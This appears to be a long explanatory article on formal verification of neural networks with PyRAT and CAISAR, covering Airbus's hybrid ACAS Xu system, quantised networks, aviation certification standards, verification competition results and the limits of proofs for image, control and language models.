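The TRUMPET project develops ways for several sites, such as hospitals, to use data together without exposing it. Protecting the data, for instance by adding noise during training, can change how a network behaves, so its robustness is worth checking. Lemesle and colleagues write that PyRAT "is being used" in the project to verify local robustness of networks with added privacy protection, but they report no networks, sizes of input change or proofs from this work.

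The only evidence about AINCEPTION is its grant, which does not show that the tools verified a defence system. The lack of published results does not rule this out, since defence results might well stay unpublished.

DeepGreen is a CEA-led programme on neural networks that run on small devices. CEA-List says the CAISAR research "will be applied" there, and Lemesle and colleagues plan to extend PyRAT to such networks together with Aidge, a software platform for embedded AI.

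SAIF is a research project under the state's France 2030 plan. In slides from 2023, Chihani lists eight tasks for CEA's team, including an open verification framework, which he assigns to CAISAR, and support in PyRAT for newer kinds of network such as transformers. PyRAT has since proved properties of vision transformers in the 2026 competition, but that work did not involve any company's product.

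CAISAR's named outside users are academic too. CEA-List mentions the Technical University of Dortmund and a laboratory for AI verification at the University of Edinburgh. It documents two cases for new users, ACAS Xu and handwritten digit recognition, both standard research examples.

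## How does a proof fit into the certification of a critical system?

Before an aircraft system can enter service, its manufacturer must convince an authority that it is safe, which in Europe is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Airbus's work with PyRAT on ACAS Xu shows where a proof can enter this process. Airbus built a hybrid system in which neural networks give advice only where PyRAT has proved that they agree with the original system's lookup table. Lemesle and colleagues write that Airbus also presented an approach to certifying the hybrid system under ED-324/ARP6983, a draft aviation standard for machine learning.

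They don't report how much of the input space PyRAT proved or how much memory the hybrid saved. The project followed a method described in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, de Grancey and colleagues, 2021), and most of the published figures come from that earlier work.

### Replacing most of a table

The standard version of ACAS Xu looks up its advice in tables that take up about 4 GB. That is a lot for an aircraft. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, give 512 MB as the memory of a recent flight management computer. Networks are far smaller, but they don't always reproduce the table's advice. The method keeps the parts of the table where they might go wrong:

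1. Cut the input space along the values listed in the table, so that every cell is a box with table entries at its corners.
2. Collect the advice at the corners of each cell. These are the permitted answers for the whole cell.
3. Try to prove that the network gives only permitted answers anywhere in the cell.
4. Store every cell without a proof, together with the table's advice for it.

Step 3 checks this property for each cell c:

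decisions_network(c) ⊆ decisions_table(c)

Suppose a table has one input, the distance to the intruder, and gives the advice "left" at 0 and 1,000 feet and "clear" at 2,000 and 3,000 feet. The permitted answers are "left" in the first cell, "left" or "clear" in the second and "clear" in the third. A network that switches from "left" to "clear" at 1,400 feet passes in all three cells. One that switches at 2,100 feet fails in the third, so the system has to store that cell.

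The verifier has to prove that no forbidden answer ever has the lowest score. If only one answer is permitted, PyRAT has to show that this answer's score stays below each of the other four. If several are permitted, at least one of them has to score lower than every forbidden answer at each point, but it can be a different one at different points. PyRAT may have to split the cell to prove that.

About 87% of the cells that Damour and colleagues examined had only one permitted answer. In the others, the network may give any of the corner answers anywhere in the cell. If the answer is "left" at one corner and "right" at another, the network could advise "right" close to the "left" corner and still pass.

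### Checking the cells

Cutting along all five inputs gives 36.8 million cells. Damour and colleagues reduced this to 304,000 by fixing the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second. They argue that these speeds are the worst case "most of the time", because the advice for slower aircraft is similar. This makes the task manageable, but the proof does not cover other speeds.

DeepPoly first checked every cell, which took about a quarter of an hour per network design. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then took two to three days on the undecided cells. At that rate, they would have taken eight to ten months for all speeds. DeepPoly did well where the scores for different advice were far apart. The difficult cells were mostly those where ACAS Xu orders an avoidance manoeuvre.

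Airbus used PyRAT for the proofs and, according to Lemesle and colleagues, PyRAT's splitting methods improved the results. Each cell proved by splitting is one fewer to store in the table. The method also works with an incomplete verifier. If PyRAT returns "unknown" or runs out of time, the system uses the table for that cell, which takes more memory but is still safe. An error is dangerous if PyRAT returns "true" for a property that does not hold.

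On the aircraft, a check module first compares the current encounter with the stored cells. If the encounter lies in one of them, the module returns the table's advice. Otherwise it calls the network. The module is ordinary software, but it has to be fast because ACAS Xu makes a decision every second.

### How much the network can replace

Damour and colleagues selected two network designs, which agreed with the table on 95.4% and 95.8% of its entries. These figures make the networks look better than they are, because 95% of the table's advice beyond 10,000 feet is "clear of conflict", and a program that always gave that answer would do about as well there. Below 5,000 feet, only 15% of the advice is "clear of conflict", and the networks agree with the table less often as the intruder gets closer.

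The share of cells proved is also a different measure from agreement at the table's entries. Christensen and colleagues put the stored cells of the two designs at 162 kB and 39 kB. A cell with three varying inputs takes 24 bytes (two corners of three 32-bit numbers each), so about 2% and 0.5% of the 304,000 cells would have had no proof. The text of the 2021 paper gives only about 4 kB for each design, which would be less than 0.1% of the cells.

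The sizes of the networks are also unclear. Christensen and colleagues give roughly 122 MB and 218 MB, while Pagetti (2023), a co-author of the 2021 paper, gives 3 MB in her slides for the networks that replace the 4 GB table. The smaller figure is close to the calculated size. A network with five inputs, six layers of 50 units and five outputs has 13,305 weights and constants, so 45 such networks stored as 32-bit numbers take up 2.4 MB.

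The networks may not take up the most memory in a complete system. If 0.5% to 2% of the 36.8 million cells had no proof, storing those cells with both corners would take roughly 8 to 33 MB. That is still far less than 4 GB, but a better verifier would then shrink the system more than a smaller network would.

### Two alternatives

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built hybrids for two simplified open-source relatives of ACAS Xu without using a verifier. They ran each network on every entry in the table and stored the entries it got wrong. In their best designs, the networks got at least 97% of the entries right. The horizontal system shrank by almost three orders of magnitude and the vertical one by more than one.

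Checking the network at every table entry is simpler than a proof and gives definite answers, but it doesn't cover the encounters between entries. A real intruder is almost never at exactly 1,000 or 2,000 feet, so the system would have to either round every encounter to a table entry or use the network at points that nobody has checked. A proof over cells covers these points.

The other alternative uses no network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compresses the tables into diagrams of yes/no questions that share their repeated parts, and these give exactly the same answers as the original tables. Boniol and colleagues argue that networks introduce errors and make verification harder, and for ACAS Xu they have a point. The hybrid needs a network, a verifier, a switch and part of the old table to reproduce tables that already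 exist. The hybrid would be easier to justify if the diagrams turned out too large or too slow for the aircraft's computer.

### Proving the 8-bit version

Airbus's networks computed with 8-bit integers, which take a quarter of the memory of 32-bit numbers. An 8-bit network stores each value as a whole number from −128 to 127 together with a scale. If the scale is 0.1, the integer 12 stands for 1.2.

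A layer then works in three steps. First, it multiplies integer inputs by integer weights and adds the products, which is exact. Next, it multiplies the sum by a factor that converts it to the next layer's scale, usually in floating-point arithmetic. Finally, it rounds the result to the nearest integer and clips it to the permitted range.

Rounding is a staircase, which a zonotope can't follow exactly, but the error has a simple limit. No number is more than 0.5 away from its nearest integer, so for any value v:

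v − 0.5 ≤ round(v) ≤ v + 0.5

The difference between round(v) and v is therefore 0.5 times some number between −1 and 1, which is exactly what a noise symbol represents:

round(v) = v + 0.5eₙₑw

The centre and the existing generators stay the same, so the analysis keeps the information about how v varies with other values. If both ends of v's range round to the same integer, the result is that integer and needs no new symbol.

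For example, if v = 3.2 + 0.6e₁, then v lies between 2.6 and 3.8 and rounds to 3 or 4. The zonotope rule gives 3.2 + 0.6e₁ + 0.5e₂, which ranges from 2.1 to 4.3. The box domain gives [3, 4], because rounding is monotonic, and PyRAT can intersect the two ranges.

Lemesle and colleagues give this rule in two conflicting forms. The first matches the derivation above. The second, probably a misprint, also raises the centre by 0.5, which would be correct for always rounding up but unsound for rounding to the nearest integer. For v = 0.2, it gives a range from 0.2 to 1.2, which excludes the true result, 0.

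Existing methods for ReLU can handle the cut-off at the ends of the range, because min(v, 127) equals 127 − ReLU(127 − v). But rounding makes properties harder to prove on small cells. In a small enough cell, every ReLU is stable, so a 32-bit network is linear there and a zonotope represents it exactly. The 8-bit version can still add a rounding error at each of its 300 units. Splitting the cell helps because more values then round to a single integer.

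A proof about the 32-bit original would not apply to the 8-bit version. Suppose that the original scores "clear of conflict" at 0.97 and "left" at 0.96. It advises the option with the lower score, "left". Rounded to the nearest 0.1, both scores become 1.0, and a program that picks the first of several equal scores advises "clear of conflict". Damour and colleagues found that the table's scores differ very little at very short range, so rounding is most likely to change the advice when the intruder is closest.

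If the inputs are also in 8 bits, an engineer has the simpler option of running the network on every combination of them. Three such inputs have only 16.8 million combinations. Five have about 1.1 trillion, which would take 13 days at a million runs per second. Lemesle and colleagues don't say what format the inputs of Airbus's networks had. With more precise inputs, there are too many combinations to test, and a proof is necessary.

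### What the draft standard covers

Aviation has standards for developing aircraft systems (ARP4754A) and their software (DO-178C). Both rely on engineers writing requirements and then code that they can trace back to those requirements. Engineers can't trace the individual weights of a neural network to requirements in this way. Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE, has been working on ED-324/ARP6983, which is meant to fill this gap.

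SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, describes a first edition that covers only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change after deployment. Manufacturers still have to assess the hazards of the whole system. Aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, and the first edition can't be used for levels A or B.

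That limit could exclude ACAS Xu. Christensen and colleagues write that a wrong advisory could have catastrophic consequences. If the hazard assessment put the networks' function at level A or B, the first edition would not cover it, even with a complete set of proofs.

The draft groups models and the data processing they need into one unit, called a machine learning constituent. In the hybrid system, this unit would presumably include the networks and the code that scales their inputs, while the check module and the stored cells could follow the existing software standard.

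The proof supports only some of the claims a manufacturer has to make. Damour and colleagues arranged their claims as an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. The full version had about 120 elements, and the table gives a simplified selection of these elements for the hybrid system.

| Claim | Main evidence | Role of the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| The table gives the right advice | Its acceptance by the authorities | None |
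| The networks follow the table outside the stored cells | Proofs for each cell | Provides the evidence |
| The stored cells get the table's advice | Review and testing of the check module | Determines which cells to store |
| The aircraft's code computes what the verified network file specifies | Comparison of their outputs, review of the conversion | None |
| Every decision arrives in time | Timing analysis on the aircraft's computer | None |
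| The whole system behaves like the original in an encounter | Simulated flights with both systems | None |

A proof helps most with the second claim. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA's guidance calls for evidence that a model is stable and robust throughout its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, and testing alone can't provide that evidence. The committee seems to expect manufacturers to use proofs, since EUROCAE (2025) announced a video in which two committee members discuss formal methods in the standard.

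The first SAE ballot on the standard ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more that August. The committee planned to publish in June 2026, but in July the page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, still listed ED-324 as a draft, and in August Christensen and colleagues called it "forthcoming". EASA was also revising its own guidance, and took comments on a new issue of its concept paper on AI until 12 August 2026.

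Airbus therefore designed its approach around a text that was not final. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues built an earlier argument for ACAS Xu on the committee's work and warned that they might have to change parts of it to fit the published version. A certification approach is a plan for convincing an authority, and Lemesle and colleagues don't claim that any authority has approved the system.

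### Linking requirements to proofs with CAISAR

An assessor needs to trace each requirement to its evidence. With a verifier alone, part of this link exists only in the engineer's notes or scripts, because a file in the original VNN-LIB format doesn't record the scaling or which network the file applies to.

A CAISAR specification can record both alongside the requirement. Alberti and colleagues mention SCADE, an industrial tool that also generates the code from the specification. CAISAR does not generate the aircraft's code, so it links the requirement only to the network file.

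A specification that reads the file "acas.onnx" would still be valid if someone retrained the network and saved it under the same name. The project's records would therefore also need a checksum of the file, a short code that changes whenever the contents do. CAISAR also often builds a new network to include the scaling, so the assessor needs evidence that the new network matches the original.

It is unclear whether Airbus used CAISAR for the hybrid system. Lemesle and colleagues do not mention CAISAR when they describe the project, and Alberti and colleagues say only that the platform has been used on industrial cases that are not public.

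### Qualifying the verifier

If engineers rely on a tool's answers instead of checking them, the assessor has to consider what happens when the tool is wrong. In aviation, tool qualification is the process of showing that a tool is reliable enough for its job. For ordinary software, DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, sets the rules according to the harm a faulty tool could do. The rules are lightest for a tool that could only fail to detect an error, and stricter for one whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software and could introduce an error.

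A verifier normally belongs in the first group. At level C, its users would mainly have to show that it does what they need, and they wouldn't need evidence of how its developers built it. That would suit a closed-source tool like PyRAT.

The hybrid system complicates this, because PyRAT's answers determine which table cells the aircraft carries. If PyRAT wrongly reported a cell as proved, the stored table would lack an entry it needs. An assessor could argue that PyRAT helps produce the aircraft's data and so belongs in the stricter group, in which case CEA would have to open its development records. Airbus could reply that PyRAT only checks the networks and that a separate program writes the table. It is unclear which view would prevail, or whether ED-324 will treat verifiers as DO-330 does. EUROCAE lists tool qualification among the topics of its video series on AI. Lemesle and colleagues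 don't mention any qualification of PyRAT.

Airbus could also rely less on PyRAT by running a second verifier on the same cells. If PyRAT could export proof certificates, Airbus would have to qualify only the program that checks them. The cell proofs would be a good place to start, because each covers a small region and should need few splits.

Whichever route Airbus took, the assessor would need more than the results. *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE* says the documentation should also contain the input data, the assumptions, the techniques and the reasons for design decisions. For PyRAT, that would include the version and settings, the checksum of each 8-bit network, the boundaries of every cell and confirmation that the runs used the sound mode on a CPU. It should also include the reasons for choosing the two fixed speeds, because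 PyRAT's proofs can't show that those speeds are the worst case.

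## What do these proofs leave uncovered?

A proof from PyRAT applies to one network file and one region of inputs. For an image classifier, that region is usually a small box around a chosen photograph, so the proof doesn't cover the new photographs the product will take in use. Proofs also become harder to find as networks and input regions grow, and even a full proof about the network doesn't cover the rest of the product. Researchers have partial solutions to each of these problems, but they usually require a new assumption.

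### Nobody has a formula for a pedestrian

Suppose a carmaker wants to prove that its car never hits a pedestrian. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) splits this into two requirements: the car detects all pedestrians, and it avoids all those it has detected. The second resembles ACAS Xu, because it concerns positions and speeds. The first has to hold for every image with a pedestrian in it, in any weather and from any camera angle, and nobody can write a formula that picks those images out of all possible grids of pixel values.

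Local robustness proofs avoid the problem by starting from existing photographs, but a picture of the same street taken a second later almost certainly lies outside the boxes around those photographs.

The MetaRoom benchmark from the 2026 competition gives an idea of how small the boxes are. Its networks have to recognise objects in a room while the camera moves slightly. The input box contains every value between the lowest and highest that each pixel takes during the movement, calculated from a detailed 3D scan of the room. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted five. But the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. They may be this small partly because the box lets all 5,376 pixel values vary independently, even though a single number, the camera's position, determines them all.

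*CAMUS* proposes to put an image simulator inside the proof. Let s be the simulator's settings, such as the weather and the number and positions of pedestrians. Let g(s) be the image it draws and p the network that looks at the image. The property becomes:

for all settings s: Φ(s, p(g(s)))

The requirement Φ can refer to s, so the user can write "the network reports a pedestrian wherever the settings place one". A proof would cover every image the simulator can draw, not just those somebody generated for testing. That includes combinations nobody thought to test, like the white truck against a bright sky that a partly self-driving car failed to distinguish in a fatal accident.

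An invented camera with three pixels, at positions 1, 2 and 3, shows what such a proof assumes. A pedestrian stands at some position s between 1 and 3. The simulator gives pixel i the brightness max(0, 1 − |s − i|), and the detector reports a pedestrian when the three values add up to more than 0.5. They always add up to 1, so the detector never misses a simulated pedestrian, and the verifier has to handle only one input, s, instead of three. A real pedestrian in a dark coat that reflects only 40% as much light gives a sum of 0.4, so the detector misses them. The proof is still valid, but it covers only pedestrians as bright as the simulated ones.

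Realistic simulators also raise practical problems. Girard-Satabin and colleagues expect them to have thousands or even millions of settings, but tested their method on a toy driving task. A verifier has to analyse the simulator together with the network, and PyRAT cannot read a rendering program full of loops and branches.

Several competition benchmarks avoid that last difficulty by using a neural network as the simulator. In cGAN, a generator takes a distance and four noise values and draws what a car's camera would see with another vehicle that far ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the estimate has to stay close to the distance requested. In 2026, PyRAT proved 8 of the 21 properties and disproved 11. A counterexample may mean that the generator drew the vehicle in the wrong place or that the second network misjudged a correct picture, but it doesn't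 show which.

LinearizeNN, the benchmark on which PyRAT settled all 60 properties by splitting the inputs, works in a similar way. Its networks steer an aircraft along a taxiway using generated camera images. Two of the four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, and the other two have to represent every difference in the surroundings, including light, weather and tarmac.

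These proofs apply to a real camera only if the generator can produce the images the camera will see. Nobody can prove that it can, because that would require the missing formula for real images. The approach still has an advantage over small boxes of pixels, since engineers can inspect the generated images and compare them with real ones. Lemesle and colleagues write only that simulators or image generation may provide an answer in the future.

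### How large a network can be

It is hard to judge how difficult a network is to verify from its size without also knowing the size of the input region. The table gives both sizes for six benchmarks from the 2026 competition. "Settled" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values that can vary | Settled by PyRAT | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
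| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 70 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 119 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 110 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| cGAN | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 19 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

PyRAT's result on VGG16, a well-known image classifier, may be less impressive than it looks, because some of the 18 properties allow a change to only one pixel, which is three numbers. The analysis then starts with three noise symbols instead of 150,528, and the input to most ReLU units barely changes across the region, so they remain stable. PyRAT's total of 15 doesn't show how many of its proofs were of this kind.

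Scale is much less of an obstacle to finding counterexamples than to proving properties, because checking a counterexample only requires running the network. On a Collins Aerospace benchmark with 1.2 million input values, PyRAT settled all six properties by finding a counterexample to each.

The main way to deal with the problem of scale is to train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six classifiers with recent methods of this type. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, his better network classified 42% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 28% both correct and robust for changes of up to 1/255. The verifier also reached no answer on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties he tried within the limit of 1,000 seconds each, which would add up to about five weeks if they were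 run one after another.

### Transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify for their size than ordinary image classifiers. The two in the competition have two or three layers and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had to keep them small and replace layer normalisation, a standard component, to make verification feasible. The properties allow each pixel to change by up to 1/255. The team also removed photographs that a simple method could already verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample, so PyRAT's score of 70 out of 200 covers only the difficult cases.

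This is progress for PyRAT. In their 2025 paper, Lemesle and colleagues wrote that work on transformers had only started. A year later, PyRAT proved more of these properties than NeuralSAT (63), but fewer than α,β-CROWN or another entrant in the competition, Vibecheck (111).

Transformers are difficult largely because of attention, the step in which they weigh parts of the input against each other. It multiplies values that both depend on the input. Suppose a zonotope analysis has x = c + p and y = d + q, where c and d are the centres and p and q are the sums of noise terms. Then:

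xy = cd + cq + dp + pq

The first three terms fit into a zonotope, but pq doesn't, because it multiplies noise symbols by each other. The simplest safe rule replaces pq with a new noise symbol whose weight is the largest possible size of p times that of q. If both maximums are 0.1, the added error is 0.01. If the input region doubles in width and both maximums grow to 0.2, the error quadruples to 0.04, and later layers can magnify it.

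Splitting also works less well here, because a product, unlike a ReLU unit, never becomes exactly linear, however small the piece.

One way to get closer to language models is to verify a small network attached to a large one, as in the safeNLP benchmark. A language model turns each sentence into a point described by 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The benchmark uses the smallest box around the points produced by many rewordings of each sentence. PyRAT proved 387 of the 1,080 properties and refuted 660.

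The proofs cover only the classifier, and a rewording that the proposers didn't try may fall outside the box. The counterexamples are doubtful too, because a point inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

The other way is to accept weaker evidence. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes bounds for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The bounds are meant to show when small changes to the numbers representing the text can't change the next word the model predicts. The method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor, and the paper checks the resulting bounds with random samples and attacks. Some bounds were wrong with a factor of 1.5. With a factor of 2, the checks found none wrong in 450 cases on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the share of cases verified at the main test size fell from 54% to 40%. Choosing a factor this way makes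 the bounds more credible, but not sound in the sense that PyRAT's are.

GPT-2 is more than 1,600 times the size of the competition's transformers, and current language models are far larger than GPT-2. No sound verifier in the competition has proved anything about a network of that kind.

### The rest of the product

Even where the inputs have a plain meaning, as in ACAS Xu, they can be wrong. If a sensor reports that an intruder is at 3,000 feet when it is at 1,700, a network with proved properties will still give advice suited to an intruder at 3,000 feet. The code that scales the inputs can also be wrong, which is another case of the embedding gap.

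A proof can account for sensor errors of a known size. If a property must hold for intruders up to 1,800 feet away and the sensor is accurate to within 50 feet, the engineer proves it for readings up to 1,850 feet. The proof doesn't cover sensor failures, such as a blocked antenna, which other parts of the safety case have to address.

A larger gap is that these proofs cover single decisions rather than a whole flight. If PyRAT has proved that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead, the network could still alternate between "left" and "right" every second. Each piece of advice would satisfy the property while the aircraft flew more or less straight at the intruder.

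Control engineers have a way to prove things about the whole sequence. They look for a safety certificate, a function V that marks some of the system's states as safe, say those where V(x) ≤ 0. Let F(x) be the state one step after x, when the network is in control. Two properties are then enough:

- whenever V(x) ≤ 0, the state x breaks no safety rule
- whenever V(x) ≤ 0, V(F(x)) ≤ 0 as well

A system that starts in a marked state moves only to other marked states, so it never breaks a rule. V can be a neural network, and the Cersyve benchmark combines the controller, the model of motion F and V into a single network for the verifier. Its systems have two to six state variables. In 2026, PyRAT settled 11 of the 12 properties, proving five and finding counterexamples to six. But on a related benchmark on keeping a small drone stable, it proved none of the 80 properties, while α,β-CROWN settled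 all of them.

In the drone benchmark, F is a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion. The proofs therefore apply to this imitation, and they cover a gust of wind or a heavier load only if F includes it. F plays the same role as the simulator does for images, but is much easier to check against measurements.

Products also change after approval, and engineers must rerun the proofs whenever they retrain the network. Comparing the new network with the old one could reduce that work. PyRAT can now read VNN-LIB 2.0 queries about several networks. It proved 40 of 50 properties in a 2026 benchmark called "isomorphic ACAS Xu", which, judging by its name, concerns pairs of networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN settled all 50.

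Changes in the surroundings are harder to handle because the product has to detect them. An aircraft can check that five numbers fall within a proved region before it relies on the network, but a car has no comparable test for whether the street ahead resembles the streets its simulator could generate.

### Could proofs make far more capable AI safe?

Some researchers think that mathematical guarantees should underpin the safety of AI systems much more capable than a collision-avoidance network. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including *Reluplex* co-author Clark Barrett, argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that other approaches can't give enough assurance for highly autonomous systems. They propose combining a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof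 others can audit. Such guarantees may not require analysing a huge language model with zonotopes. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, suggest that powerful AI could write programs along with proofs that they are safe, since a small, simple program can check a finished proof, however hard it was to find.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues mainly that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as its model of the world is accurate. The dangers people fear most, such as engineered diseases or the manipulation of people, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model precisely. This is the dark coat problem on a much larger scale, and a better verifier would not solve it. Dickson also doubts that AI will make such modelling much easier before dangerous systems arrive.

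AI has already helped build a verifier. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It came second in the 2026 competition, one place ahead of PyRAT, and the organisers counted no wrong answers against it. This is a reason to expect faster progress on proofs, but it has little bearing on whether anyone can write an accurate model of the world or a formula for harm.

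Lemesle and colleagues at the CEA mention language models only as a sign of how widespread AI has become. They aim to validate networks for use in high-risk systems, and they plan to work on better splitting, transformers and embedded devices. CEA-List also criticizes its own field, writing that the usual test problems seem "far removed from the needs of industrial end-users" and that there is a wide gap between what people can specify and what tools can verify.
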